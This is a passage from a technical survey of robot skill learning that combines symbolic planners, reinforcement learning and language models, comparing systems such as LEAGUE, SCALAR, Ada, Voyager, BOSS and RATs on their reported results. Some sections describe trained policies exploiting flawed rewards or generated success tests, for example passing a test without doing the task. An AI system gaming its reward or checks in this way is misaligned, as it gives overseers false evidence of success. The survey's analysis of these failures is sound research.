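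These tests provide only limited evidence that the learned skills helped. In simulation, a motion planner alone had stacked cubes about as well as LEAGUE, so reinforcement learning may have contributed little to the 8 successes in 10. Stowing depended more on contact with the cabinets, but the real-robot tests did not include peg insertion, and skills of that kind were one of the main reasons for training policies.

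### Why dense rewards are hard to write

Cheng and Xu list the supply of operators, the supply of dense rewards and the perception software as limits of LEAGUE. The need for dense rewards is hard to remove. In *Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning*, Lu, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of LEAGUE that earned a reward only when all of an operator's effects were true. They trained it on five simulated skills, including opening a drawer and lifting a nut off a peg. Average success over ten seeds ranged from 0% to 14%. Their own method, in which a language model wrote dense rewards, reached 89% to 100%. The original LEAGUE has dense rewards, so these results reveal little about its overall quality, but they show how much such a system can lose without them.

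Even experienced people have trouble writing good ones. Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *LEACL*, adapted LEAGUE to five household tasks from LIBERO and wrote dense rewards for every subtask by hand. They compared it with their own method, LEACL, which rewards only success. A language model divides each task into subtasks and defines easier and harder versions of them for the robot to practise. In another comparison, people designed the subtasks and practice versions themselves. The success rates are averages over five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each run:

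| Task | Adapted LEAGUE, dense rewards | LEACL | Practice designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the bottom drawer | 99.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 71.0% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Put the ketchup in the basket | 29.8% | 89.4% | 86.3% |
| Turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it | 21.1% | 60.6% | 79.7% |
| Put the mug in the microwave and close it | 0.0% | 75.9% | 89.0% |

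The dense rewards worked well for the drawer, which needs only two subtasks, but badly for most of the longer tasks. Results also varied greatly between training runs. For the ketchup, the average was 29.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±50.6 percentage points, an interval wider than the full range from 0% to 100%.

Dividing the tasks into subtasks wasn't enough by itself. When the robot was rewarded only for success and had no easier versions of the subtasks to train on, it scored zero on three of the five tasks. For example, it could learn to reach a drawer but not discover how to grasp the handle.

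The experiment tests only part of LEAGUE's design. Heravi and colleagues replaced its learning algorithm, SAC, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and their description of the adapted version mentions neither the motion planner nor a separate restricted state for each operator. The results are therefore better evidence about hand-written rewards than about LEAGUE itself.

Heravi and colleagues give several reasons for the poor results. Seemingly small choices matter, such as whether a reward for lifting measures the height of the gripper or of the object. A reward that suits a bowl may be useless or harmful for a ketchup bottle. The reward for partial progress must also be in proportion to the reward for finishing, or the robot may collect the partial reward and neglect to finish. They found that dense rewards often produced sloppy movements that made progress but weren't precise enough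 to satisfy all the predicates in the goal.

LEAGUE's formula for Pick has a similar weakness: it keeps rewarding a gripper that only hovers near the peg. Lu and colleagues avoid this by asking the language model for a reward based on change. In their drawer example, the model's code takes the gripper's previous distance from the handle, subtracts the current distance, and divides by the furthest the gripper can move in one step. The reward is zero if the gripper hovers and negative if it backs away. Once the robot holds the handle, the code switches to measuring how far the handle has moved away from the cabinet.

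Dense rewards worked well for Lu and colleagues and badly for Heravi and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. Lu and colleagues trained one operator at a time, with rewards that tracked its effects in order. Most of Heravi and colleagues' tasks had four to six subtasks, so a badly balanced reward had more chances to cause trouble. The studies also used different simulated tasks, and neither compared model-written rewards with human-written ones for the same skills.

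### Giving the human work to a language model

The best-known early system for writing rewards with a language model is Eureka, from 2023. It gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and asked for several reward functions. It then trained a policy with each one and reported the results to GPT-4, which wrote improved versions. The generated rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. This is a reason to doubt Heravi and colleagues' view that their hand-written rewards are a likely upper limit for generated ones. However, Eureka wrote rewards for tasks that people had already defined, and did not have to divide a long task into skills that would work in sequence.

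LEAGUE++, which Cheng and Xu presented with Zhaoyi Li and Kelin Yu at a 2024 workshop, adds a language model to LEAGUE's approach to planning and training. The model breaks down the task, creates operators and writes a dense reward for each skill, while reinforcement learning still trains the policies. In the peg example, the model would have to produce the sequence of picking and inserting, the preconditions and effects of both steps, and code that measures how close the peg is to being in the hole.

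In *Plan-Seq-Learn* (2024), Dalal, Chiruvolu and colleagues also used a language model's plan to guide reinforcement learning. They argued that language-model planners relied on predefined skill libraries and left open how a robot should acquire those skills. Many tasks also require fine adjustments during movement, so the robot must be able to change its low-level actions.

Automatic reward writing can introduce errors. If the code crashes, the system can detect this immediately and ask for another version. Code that runs but measures the distance to the wrong object is harder to notice, because the robot may train for a long time before the mistake shows in its behaviour. The planning files in *Planetarium* had a similar weakness, since most could be solved but described the wrong problem. LEAGUE++ includes a component called the Metrics Inspector to check generated rewards, and compares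 reward generation for StowHammer with and without it.

LEAGUE++ also keeps a symbolic skill library and uses it to warm-start new policies. Training for a new skill begins with the network of a semantically related skill instead of random weights. A robot learning to insert a coffee pod might start from its policy for inserting a peg, which already moves an object into an opening. LEAGUE had reused skills in MakeCoffee, where the old and new tasks shared the operators Pick, Pull and Push. Choosing skills by meaning also allows reuse when the operators have different names.

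Skills with related meanings may still require different movements. A drawer opens in a straight line and a microwave door in an arc, so a policy for one might be a poor starting point for the other. If each policy receives only the objects in its operator, a skill involving one object also has different inputs from a skill involving two. The most useful starting policy would then match the new skill in its inputs and movement as well as its description.

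The developers tested LEAGUE++ on StackAtTarget, PegInHole, StowHammer and ServeCoffee, using the last to study skill reuse. LEAGUE++ outperformed the baselines, and starting from existing skills made training on ServeCoffee more efficient. *Continual Robot Learning via Language-Guided Skill Acquisition* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of this work and calls the system LG-SAIL (Language Models Guided Sequential, Adaptive, and Incremental Skill Learning). The language model has the same three jobs, and the system still uses a symbolic library and warm starts. The evaluation is broader. LG-SAIL outperformed the baselines in six simulated domains from two benchmarks, and the developers also demonstrated it on a physical robot.

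### Can LEAGUE++ add a missing operator?

Accounts differ on whether LEAGUE++ can create operators automatically. The LEAGUE++ paper lists this among the system's automatic functions, and Heravi and colleagues also credit it with the ability. But Lu and colleagues write that it assumes a fully specified planning domain and cannot recover when an operator for a new object is missing. They also criticise it for using a single generated reward per skill, whereas their own system trains with several competing rewards.

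Both descriptions of the operators could be accurate if LEAGUE++ creates them while setting up a task and doesn't add more when planning fails. Suppose the model writes Pick and Insert for the peg task, and planning then fails because another peg already fills the only hole. To continue, the system would have to recognise that it needs an operator such as Remove(?object, ?hole), write it, and train a policy for it. Being able to create Pick and Insert at the start doesn't guarantee that it can do this. The developers' summary of LEAGUE++ doesn't specify whether the system can also create operators after a planning failure, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

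The language model can also write an incorrect operator. If it leaves IsClear(?hole) out of the preconditions for Insert, the planner may tell the robot to push a peg into a full hole. LEAGUE's training loop would record a failed skill and schedule more practice, although no policy could succeed. Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) use such results to correct the operator in *SCALAR*. Their language model proposes skills with preconditions and effects, reinforcement learning trains the policies, and the model then uses the results of running them to revise its descriptions. They designed this loop because earlier methods had the model write skills or rewards once, with no feedback to correct mistakes.

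Revising an operator still requires predicates that can express the correction. Heravi and colleagues give their language model a complete list of predicates, and Lu and colleagues assume that the available predicates are enough to define any missing operator. With the predicates in the peg example, a model could restore IsClear(?hole) as a precondition, but it could not require Pick to hold the peg straight, because Holding(peg1) is true whether the peg is straight or tilted.

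## Proposing operators that the planner lacks

Suppose a robot can pick up a coffee pod from a table and put it in the machine, but the pod is in a closed drawer. The robot has no operators for opening the drawer or taking the pod out, so the planner finds no plan. LEAGUE would need a person to write the two operators. A language model can propose them, because its training text often describes how people use drawers. But the proposals may be wrong, and the robot still has to learn the movements.

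### Noticing that a skill is missing

A failed search is the clearest sign of a missing operator. In an example from *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025), a classical planner reported that a microwave task was unsolvable. The language model found that no action could make microwave-on true and named the missing action, turn-on-microwave.

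A search can also fail because the goal is impossible or the problem file is wrong. For instance, LLM+P produced incomplete problem files for a floor-painting task. A system that attributed the resulting failures to a missing skill might invent an operator for jumping between tiles.

Planning can't reveal a missing policy, so systems check the library or test its policies. The robot in *An LLM-Driven Closed-Loop Autonomous Learning Framework for Robots Facing Uncovered Tasks* (2026) starts learning when its library holds no suitable method. In *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026), a language model chooses a stored policy for each sub-goal, and the robot tries it a few times. If most trials fail, the model chooses another. The system trains a new policy only after reaching a fixed limit on switches. This avoids training duplicates,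 but a few trials are a weak test. A policy that works only 40% of the time has a 35% chance of succeeding in at least two of three trials.

### A coffee pod in a closed drawer

Lu and colleagues combine a language model with a breadth-first search, which examines all states one action away before those two actions away. In the drawer task, the search works like this:

1. The system gives the model the current state, the goal, the new object and the existing operators, and asks for one new operator that the robot could carry out now. It samples five answers and keeps the most common, open-drawer, which has a drawer and a gripper as parameters.
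2. The system fills in the preconditions by copying facts about the parameters from the current state, such as that the drawer is not open and the gripper is not grasping it.
3. The model lists the effects in order. The gripper grasps the drawer, then the drawer is open. The system replaces this particular drawer with a placeholder, so that the operator applies to any drawer.
4. A purely symbolic search looks ahead to see whether the goal is now within reach. It isn't, because no operator takes a pod out of a drawer.
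5. The system applies every operator whose preconditions hold and puts the resulting states in a queue. When it comes to the state with the open drawer, it asks the model again and gets pick-up-from-drawer. The look-ahead then finds a complete plan.

Copying an operator's preconditions from the state makes it less likely that one is left out. But it can also add preconditions that happened to be true in that state and aren't needed, and the planner might then rule out the operator in other situations where it would work.

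The robot now starts carrying out the plan, and when it reaches an operator without a policy, it trains one. The operator's ordered effects become sub-goals, so the robot learns to grasp the handle before it receives any reward for opening the drawer. The language model writes three reward functions, and the system trains a separate policy with each. The system discards code that crashes and drops the worst remaining candidate every 200,000 steps. For the next sub-goal, the model writes three new functions that reuse the grasping code that survived.

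The rewards grow tenfold from one effect to the next. While the robot learns to grasp the handle, the model's reward function gives it between −1 and 1 per step and 10 for a successful grasp. For opening the drawer, it gives between −10 and 10 per step and 100 for success. The robot therefore earns far less for holding the handle without pulling than for opening the drawer, which guards against the badly balanced rewards that Heravi and colleagues described.

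### What the two experiments show

Lu and colleagues tested the search for operators and the training of skills separately. They compared the search with an agent that explores by reinforcement learning until it happens to reach a state from which the old operators can finish the task. They compared the training with a method that rewards the agent for each effect but gives it no guidance between effects.

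| Task | Operators found, model and planner | Operators found, exploration | Skill success, model's rewards | Skill success, bonuses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a lid off a pot | 10/10 | 10/10 | 99% | 58% |
| Take a nut off a peg | 10/10 | 0/10 | 89% | 13% |
| Take a pod out of an open box | 10/10 | 0/10 | 100% | 7% |
| Take a pod out of a closed drawer | 7/10 | 0/10 | 99% for each of two skills | 0% for both |

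Exploration worked for the lid because an arm moving at random can knock it aside, but such an arm is very unlikely to open a drawer and lift out a pod. The comparison is uneven, because the exploring agent had to change the scene physically, while the model only had to name the change. The model and planner took between 45 seconds and 11 minutes, compared with more than seven hours of exploration on the three harder tasks, but the shorter times exclude training the skills, which took hundreds of thousands of further steps for each effect. The drawer result is uncertain, since 7 successes in 10 runs fit any true success rate from about 35% to 93%.

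The comparison with bonuses alone is better evidence that the model's dense rewards helped than the comparison with a sparse-reward LEAGUE. Lu and colleagues also argue that three competing reward functions are safer than the single one in LEAGUE++. But they did not run LEAGUE++ or train with only one function, so their only evidence is how the three candidates differed during training.

All the runs were in simulation, and the system used privileged state to check each effect and confirm that nothing else had changed. People supplied the predicates, and the robot could already recognise a drawer as a container and test whether it was open. The new objects were everyday items, which suits a language model. Lu and colleagues gave no success rate for the complete task, from the failed plan to placing the pod in the machine.

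### Building a library of operators from instructions

Lu and colleagues add an operator when a particular task has no plan. *Learning adaptive planning representations with natural language guidance* (Wong, Mao and colleagues, 2023) introduces Ada (Action Domain Acquisition), which builds a library of operators from a whole collection of instructions. For "Bring a hot egg to the table", the language model first writes a rough plan, which may include actions that don't exist yet, such as heat-object. It then defines each unknown action as an operator. To heat an object, the agent must be holding it at a microwave, and afterwards the object is hot. The system deletes any predicate that isn't on a list supplied by people.

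A classical planner tries to solve the tasks with these operators, and a lower-level search looks for actions that produce each operator's effects. Ada then scores every operator:

score = times the agent achieved the operator's effects / times the operator appeared in a plan

It keeps an operator if both the score and the number of appearances exceed set thresholds. This filter removed many plausible proposals. For instance, one operator cleaned objects with a towel, but in the simulated household, an object became clean only after the agent washed it in a sink.

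Wong and colleagues tested Ada with GPT-3.5 in two environments. Mini Minecraft is a two-dimensional game of gathering materials and crafting objects, and ALFRED is a simulated household. The other methods had the model supply only the goal, a list of sub-goals, or a library of Python functions in the style of Voyager:

| What the model supplies | Mining | Crafting | Mining and crafting combined | ALFRED |
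|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 31% | 9% | 9% | 21% |
| Sub-goals | 33% | 36% | 6% | 2% |
| Code library | 15% | 39% | 10% | 2% |
| Goal and operators (Ada) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |

The combined tasks are the best evidence that Ada can reuse its operators. It learned them only from the separate mining and crafting tasks, but solved combined tasks that needed up to 26 operators in a row. In every ALFRED run, Ada recovered seven of the eight operators that the benchmark's designers had written. The eighth, slicing, can be done with either of two knives, and Ada sometimes learned only one of them.

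The code method's library grew to hundreds of functions, and the language model had to sequence them without a planner. Ada had both a compact library and a classical planner, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from the operators and how much from the planner. The gap remained large when Wong and colleagues gave the code method GPT-4, but GPT-4 and the original model are both far weaker than today's models.

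The 79% for ALFRED is also generous. Wong and colleagues scored Ada on the same tasks it had already gone through twice. They counted a task as solved if any of four translations of its instruction led to success. They had also removed 27 of the 250 tasks because their instructions left out the object or the skill. The agent could call a built-in function to move to any location, so the tests involved little physical control.

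The score Ada gives an operator depends on the lower-level search as well as the operator itself. In ALFRED, the search stopped after 50 nodes, so a correct operator could fail because the search ended before reaching its effects. Wong and colleagues consider this useful because the library then contains steps the agent can carry out. With a stronger controller, operators that Ada rejected might be worth keeping.

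### Correcting operators with training results

SCALAR can repair faulty operators as well as reject them. Zabounidis and colleagues tested it in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights enemies. The language model reads the game manual and proposes skills. It proposed 12 for collecting a diamond, and the system kept 8 after removing those that the agent couldn't reach or that added nothing new. The system then used reinforcement learning to train a policy for each skill the plan required.

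When a policy begins to succeed, the language model compares ten successful episodes with the operator's description. It needs the whole episode because the start and end can be misleading. For example, a pickaxe might take three pieces of iron when the operator lists only two. The agent occasionally finds a third piece along the way and succeeds. The start and end alone would suggest that two pieces are enough, but the full episode shows the agent picking up the third. If the model changes the operator, the system discards the partly trained policy and starts again.

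In practice, the model mostly asked for too much. It estimated that the agent needed 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron before going for a diamond, and the episodes showed that 9, 5 and 1 were enough. The results are averages over five training runs of a billion frames each:

| Method | Collect a diamond | Grow and eat a plant | Enter the dungeon | Enter the Gnomish Mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of six other methods | 46.9% | 55.3% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
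| SCALAR | 88.2% | 91.7% | 58.4% | 9.1% |
| Without saved states | 88.2% | 90.7% | 58.9% | 1.3% |
| Without saved states or corrections | 67.3% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 0.0% |

The saved states let the agent practise late skills directly, as in LEAGUE. They made no difference for diamonds, so the fall from 88.2% to 67.3% came from removing the corrections. The paper also attributes the drop from 9% to zero in the Gnomish Mines to removing the corrections, but most of it came from removing the saved states. The corrections mattered most for the plant, which takes about 600 steps to ripen. The manual doesn't mention that the agent has to eat, drink and sleep to survive that long, and the model learned this from successful episodes.

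Zabounidis and colleagues also changed the game's recipes after training. When a pickaxe required two pieces of iron instead of one, SCALAR's success rate fell to 5.4%. With further corrections, it recovered to 86.1%. Changing a recipe that the agent didn't need had almost no effect.

SCALAR did worse than the other methods at entering the dungeon because it practises only what the plan requires. The other agents earned rewards for every achievement, so they learned to fight on the way, which helped them survive in the dungeon. SCALAR's performance also depends on the type of network. With a transformer, which has a memory of past observations, it collected diamonds in 45.0% of episodes and never ate a plant, a failure that Zabounidis and colleagues could not explain.

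SCALAR's training method also addresses a weakness of LEAGUE, which can't trace a failed insertion back to a tilted grasp. SCALAR keeps training the earlier skills along with the new one, and rewards from later skills count towards the earlier ones. When collecting iron, for example, the agent learns not to end up badly hurt next to an enemy, even though the predicate for having iron would be true either way. The policy can thus learn something that the predicates don't represent, but the planner can't use it because SCALAR's set of predicates is fixed.

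### Inventing predicates

A planner can't plan to straighten a tilted peg without a predicate for tilt. Lu and colleagues, Ada and SCALAR all rely on people to define the predicates, but newer systems try to invent them.

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard et al., 2025) starts with working skills but no predicates or operators. The robot tries the skills in different orders and records images of what happens. If the operators learned so far predict that two runs of the same skill will succeed, but one run fails, the description must be missing some relevant difference between them. The system shows GPT-5 both runs and asks for a predicate that separates them. In the peg example, one run might try to insert a straight peg and the other a tilted one, and the model might propose IsAligned(?peg). The system keeps a proposed predicate only if it also helps explain the other recorded runs.

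In a simulated kitchen, SkillWrapper solved 74% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, compared with 81% and 58% for operators written by an expert. When GPT-5 invented predicates in batches from all the images, without the paired runs, the figures were 23% and 2%. SkillWrapper also correctly returned no plan for every impossible problem, which matters if a failed search is used as a sign of a missing skill. However, the method assumes that the robot can already tell whether each run succeeded.

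A system must also judge whether a predicate is true. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Pix2Pred, in which GPT-4o both proposes predicates and judges them from images. It failed to propose HandEmpty without carefully designed prompts. Even when the researchers supplied the correct predicates for clearing toys off a table and wiping it, Pix2Pred produced workable plans in only 47% of training scenes and 33% of test scenes, largely because it misjudged cluttered images.

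The paper's own system, UniPred, reached 94% and 92%. Its language model guesses which actions make a predicate true or false, and the system trains a small network to recognise the predicate in demonstrations. If the network can't fit the guess, the language model revises the guess. UniPred takes more preparation because people recorded 20 demonstrations for each set of tasks and divided them into actions by hand.

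Some changes don't fit into ordinary operators even with the right predicates. For example, after a robot turns on a tap, the jug keeps filling while the robot does something else. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore learns delayed processes as well as predicates, with a language model writing the predicates as short Python programs. The system solved nearly all test tasks in three simulated environments and over 80% in two others, while a version that learned nothing new scored close to zero. An earlier method had trouble with these tasks even when given all the predicates, because it couldn't represent different delays. ExoPredicator's model of boiling water included spills when no jug stood under the tap, but omitted spills when the jug was already full.

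Robots can also learn predicates from practice, without a language model. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that can't grasp a hammer because it is in a closed drawer. The system, ReSYNC, uses reinforcement learning to find a movement that makes the old plan work again, in this case pulling the drawer. It then looks for a predicate that explains why this helped. At first, "the drawer is open" and "the hammer is in an open drawer" explain it equally well. The system therefore simulates the same skill with other objects and with an empty open drawer, which leaves only the more general predicate, IsOpen.

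With IsOpen, the planner can open a drawer before a failure occurs. On new arrangements of the drawer task, ReSYNC succeeded in 96% of trials. A robot that had the same pulling skill but used it only after a failure succeeded in 1%, and GPT-5.4, planning with the same skills and one worked example, succeeded in 29%. All three could make the pulling movement, so the difference came from deciding when to use it. After ReSYNC learned to clear blocks out of the way, its success rate on these earlier tasks was lower, at 76%. The system assumes that the robot can detect a failure and identify the object responsible, and people still had to choose a series of training tasks that would produce useful failures.

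## Agents that choose their own practice tasks

ReSYNC relied on people to choose its training tasks, but other systems leave this choice to a language model. The agent considers its surroundings and its existing skills, picks a task to try, and stores what works. An attempt is wasted if the task is impossible, too easy to teach the agent anything, or of no use later. The agent also has to find out whether it succeeded at a task that nobody anticipated.

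### Finding the next task in Minecraft

Minecraft players make tools of wood first, then of stone, iron and diamond, and need the earlier tools to get the later ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent that works its way up without being given tasks. It repeats this cycle:

1. GPT-4 receives the agent's inventory, position and nearby blocks, with lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. The prompt asks for one new task that is not yet too hard.
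2. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. It can call stored skills, and the prompt includes the five most relevant ones.
3. The function runs, and GPT-4 receives any error messages and reports from the game, for example that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks.
4. A second copy of GPT-4, the critic, reads the agent's state and decides whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the critic suggests a correction and GPT-4 rewrites the function. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.
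5. If the critic accepts the result, Voyager stores the function with a short description, so that it can later search for skills by meaning.

People influenced Voyager's choice of tasks through the prompt. The prompt left out health, hunger and the time of day until the agent had completed 15 tasks, so that early tasks would be simple. It also ruled out all building, placing, planting and trading, because the critic could read the inventory but couldn't see the screen. Voyager therefore learned mostly how to obtain things, and *VoyagerVision* (2025) likewise describes its curriculum as focused on collecting resources. When people acted as critics instead, Voyager could also build a house.

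In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang and colleagues compared it with. It made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds on average, while AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that splits a goal into smaller ones, took 92. Only Voyager made a diamond tool, in one of three runs.

When Wang and colleagues had tasks chosen at random instead of by GPT-4, the agent found 93% fewer items. Random choice is a weak baseline in Minecraft, because an agent without the right pickaxe can't mine diamonds however well it writes code. A curriculum written by people is a fairer comparison, and it also did worse than GPT-4's, which could take account of what the agent had and where it was. Removing the critic cut the number of items by 73%, because the agent no longer had a reliable way to decide whether to repeat a task or move on.

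The skill library mattered less at first. Without it, Voyager took 7 rounds instead of 6 to make a wooden tool, and 9 instead of 11 to make a stone tool. The difference grew later, when the agent without a library found fewer and fewer new items and never made a diamond tool.

Wang and colleagues then put the agents in a new world with an empty inventory and gave them four unfamiliar tasks. The table shows successful trials, with the average number of prompting rounds in brackets:

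| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 3 of 3 (19) | 3 of 3 (18) | 3 of 3 (21) | 3 of 3 (18) |
| Voyager without its library | 2 of 3 (36) | 3 of 3 (30) | 3 of 3 (27) | 3 of 3 (26) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1 of 3 (39) | 1 of 3 (30) | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (30) |
| AutoGPT | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Voyager could do nearly all of these tasks without its skill library, so the stored skills mainly saved time. AutoGPT gained more from it, going from no successes to 4 in 12 trials, which suggests that the skills are useful outside the system that wrote them. With three trials per task, the size of either effect is very uncertain.

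### What the game's software does for the agent

Voyager's programs call Mineflayer, a software interface that controls a Minecraft character, and eight functions that Wang and colleagues wrote. One of these, mineBlock, takes the name of a material and a number. It finds blocks of that material within 32 blocks of the agent, goes to them, breaks them and collects the pieces. Another attacks a creature and picks up whatever the creature drops.

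A robot would have to find each object in camera images, grip it and notice if it slipped. Voyager also receives the exact name and quantity of every item it carries, which would count as privileged state in a robot simulator.

Even with this information, the critic sometimes failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as evidence that the agent had killed a spider. GPT-4 also proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game. Odyssey, a later Minecraft agent, relies less on such proposals because it starts with a large library of skills that people prepared.

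### Practising combinations of known skills

Skills that work separately can still fail in sequence, as SayCan's did with drawers. In *Bootstrap Your Own Skills* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore had a robot practise sequences of skills. Their system, BOSS, starts with a single policy that can follow many short instructions, such as "pick up the mug". They trained this policy on 73,000 recorded demonstrations for tests in ALFRED, a simulated household.

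BOSS begins each practice episode with a skill that its value function rates as likely to succeed. The language model LLaMA-13B then reads the list of skills and the steps completed so far, and suggests what to do next. BOSS tries the stored skill closest to the suggestion. The episode continues until a skill fails or the chain of skills reaches its maximum length, and the policy receives a reward of 1 for each completed skill. The language model also writes one instruction for the whole chain, which becomes a new skill that later chains can include. For example, picking up a pillow from a chair and putting it on a couch becomes the skill of moving the pillow to the couch.

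The agent uses a language model to narrow the choice of skill chains to practice. Twenty skills can form 3.2 million chains of five, and few of them accomplish anything a person would want.

Zhang and colleagues had BOSS practise for 500,000 steps in each of four unfamiliar homes, then tested it on ten tasks per home. They compared the results with those of a policy trained directly on the test tasks, and left out the longest tasks because even that policy couldn't learn them. On tasks of two to four steps, BOSS achieved 57% of that policy's success rate, and all the other methods scored zero.

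Another method practised single skills in the same homes as BOSS, for the same number of practice steps, and used a language model to plan. On average it completed as many individual steps of a task as BOSS, but it never finished a whole task. Practice in the new home was therefore enough for partial progress, but finishing a task seems to have required practice in moving from one skill to the next.

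To test the language model's contribution, Zhang and colleagues also had BOSS choose each next skill at random. The robot's score for completed steps, relative to the reference policy, fell from 0.57 to 0.43. With a much smaller language model, the score was 0.49. Choosing at random made the library grow faster, but many of the new skills were repetitive or pointless chains, so the number of skills in a library is a poor measure of what an agent has gained from practice.

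BOSS's results on a real robot arm were more modest. After training on 6,000 demonstrations and practising for about 17 minutes, BOSS succeeded in 50% of trials on two-step tasks, compared with 65% for a language-model planner that hadn't practised. On four-step tasks, BOSS succeeded in 15% and the planner in none. People had to reset the scene between practice episodes, and BOSS needed a way to detect success for every starting skill.

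BOSS also can't learn a new kind of movement. If none of its starting skills involves grasping, no chain of them will either.

### Learning a first skill from scratch

In *Agentic Skill Discovery* (Zhao, Weber and Wermter, 2024; journal version 2026), a simulated robot arm starts with no skills. It faces a table with two cubes, a plate and a drawer. GPT-3.5 reads the code that describes the scene, along with the tasks the robot has already learned or failed to learn, and proposes another task.

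For each proposed task, GPT-3.5 writes three tests of success and three reward functions for each test. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each reward function. The system keeps the best reward function, asks GPT-3.5 to improve it, and trains again, for three rounds. Each task takes about six hours on six graphics cards.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the same model writes both the reward and the test. If the test is wrong, a policy can pass it without doing the task, and the system will store a useless skill and build later proposals on it. To catch such errors, a separate model, GPT-4V, checks video frames of each passing policy to judge whether the robot did the task.

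Zhao and colleagues also checked the policies themselves. Their counts for 21 tasks add up as follows:

| | Policies | Real successes, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Passed GPT-3.5's test | 220 | 117 (53%) |
| Passed GPT-3.5's test and GPT-4V's check | 111 | 102 (92%) |

Nearly half of the policies that the generated tests accepted were wrong. GPT-4V removed most of these but also rejected 15 good policies. For "close the drawer with cube A inside", every policy that passed the test had failed the task. The 92% figure is somewhat inflated because half of the accepted policies came from two easy tasks that only required moving the gripper to a position. Without those two tasks, it is 84%.

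Zhao and colleagues stopped after 24 proposals, from which the robot had gained 17 skills. The 17 include close variants, such as "reach cube A", "reach cube B" and "move end-effector over cube A". Some of GPT-3.5's proposals were poor, such as closing a drawer that was already closed and swapping two cubes without grasping them.

The robot also had trouble with longer tasks such as stacking the cubes, because it learned to pick one up and then held it in the air. The system split the task in two and trained the second step from the state in which "pick up cube A" had ended, starting with that skill's network. This produced one working policy for stacking and three for putting a cube on the plate. Stacking remained difficult, and only 1 of the 24 policies that passed the generated tests actually worked.

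Zhao and colleagues' results show that a robot can learn useful skills from tasks GPT-3.5 proposes. They don't show that those tasks are better than others, because the study didn't compare them with random tasks or a list written by people. *SoK* calls finding skills without task definitions or success signals from people a key open question. Agentic Skill Discovery comes close to doing this, but its dependence on a second judge shows how hard it is to work without a reliable success signal.

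### Choosing tasks that are new but learnable

Voyager and Agentic Skill Discovery ask a language model in ordinary words for tasks of suitable difficulty. In 2026, Zhang, Ge and colleagues, in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, added a formula. Their system, RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), lets a robot play in simulation before anyone gives it a task. A language model suggests several things to try, and RATs ranks them:

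score = novelty × learnability

novelty = average of 1/√(n + 1) over the object–skill pairs in the task

learnability = 4r(1 − r)

Here n is the number of times the robot has tried a skill on an object, so an untried pair scores 1 and a pair it has tried three times scores 0.5. The value r estimates how often the required skills succeed. Learnability is highest when r is 0.5 and falls to zero when the skills always fail or always succeed. RATs uses the lower end of a confidence interval for r, instead of the raw success rate, to avoid trusting a lucky first success.

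In the fifteenth round of one run, the robot was in front of a cabinet with a partly open drawer, and the model suggested five tasks:

| Suggested task | r | Learnability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the tissue box | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Push the top drawer closed | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Pull the drawer further open | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Put the black cloth in the drawer | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
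| Pick up the black cloth | – | – | Excluded |

RATs excluded the last task because the simulator didn't support it. The other four were all new, so RATs compared them on learnability and chose the tissue box. The robot's lifting function had worked in 5 of 12 uses, which gives a cautious estimate of 0.19 for its success rate. The robot failed to lift the box in four attempts because its grasp was off-centre, so RATs drafted a function that moves a grasp towards the middle of an object.

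Once RATs has chosen a task, one agent plans it, another writes the program, and others check each step and diagnose failures. In LIBERO-PRO, an agent also writes the goal as predicates, such as the butter being on the plate, so the simulator can test for success. When no predicate is available, a model judges the outcome from images. RATs extracts reusable functions from successful programs. LRLL also explores its own tasks, but turns its experience into functions in a separate phase.

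A failed task can be useful later. In the second round, the robot failed to open a drawer because it pulled in the wrong direction. RATs then wrote one function to calculate the direction and another to choose a suitable grasp. Both functions helped the robot open a drawer in the sixteenth round and a cabinet during testing.

### Did the robot benefit from choosing its tasks?

RATs started with a set of primitives, 13 of them in MolmoSpaces, a benchmark set in simulated homes. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro and played for 50 rounds there and 50 in LIBERO-PRO. Zhang and colleagues then froze the skill library it had built in each environment and tested it on new tasks there.

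On 60 LIBERO-PRO tasks, they compared RATs' chosen tasks with 50 rounds of random ones. They tested the libraries in RATs and also in CaP-Agent0, the coding agent from *CaP-X*:

| Practice before the test | Success with CaP-Agent0 | Success with RATs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| Random tasks | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| Tasks chosen by RATs | 32.3% | 44.3% |

The full RATs system scored 44.3%, compared with 23.2% for CaP-Agent0 without practice. RATs gains 13 of those 21 percentage points without any practice, through the way it plans, checks and retries during the test, and practice adds the other eight.

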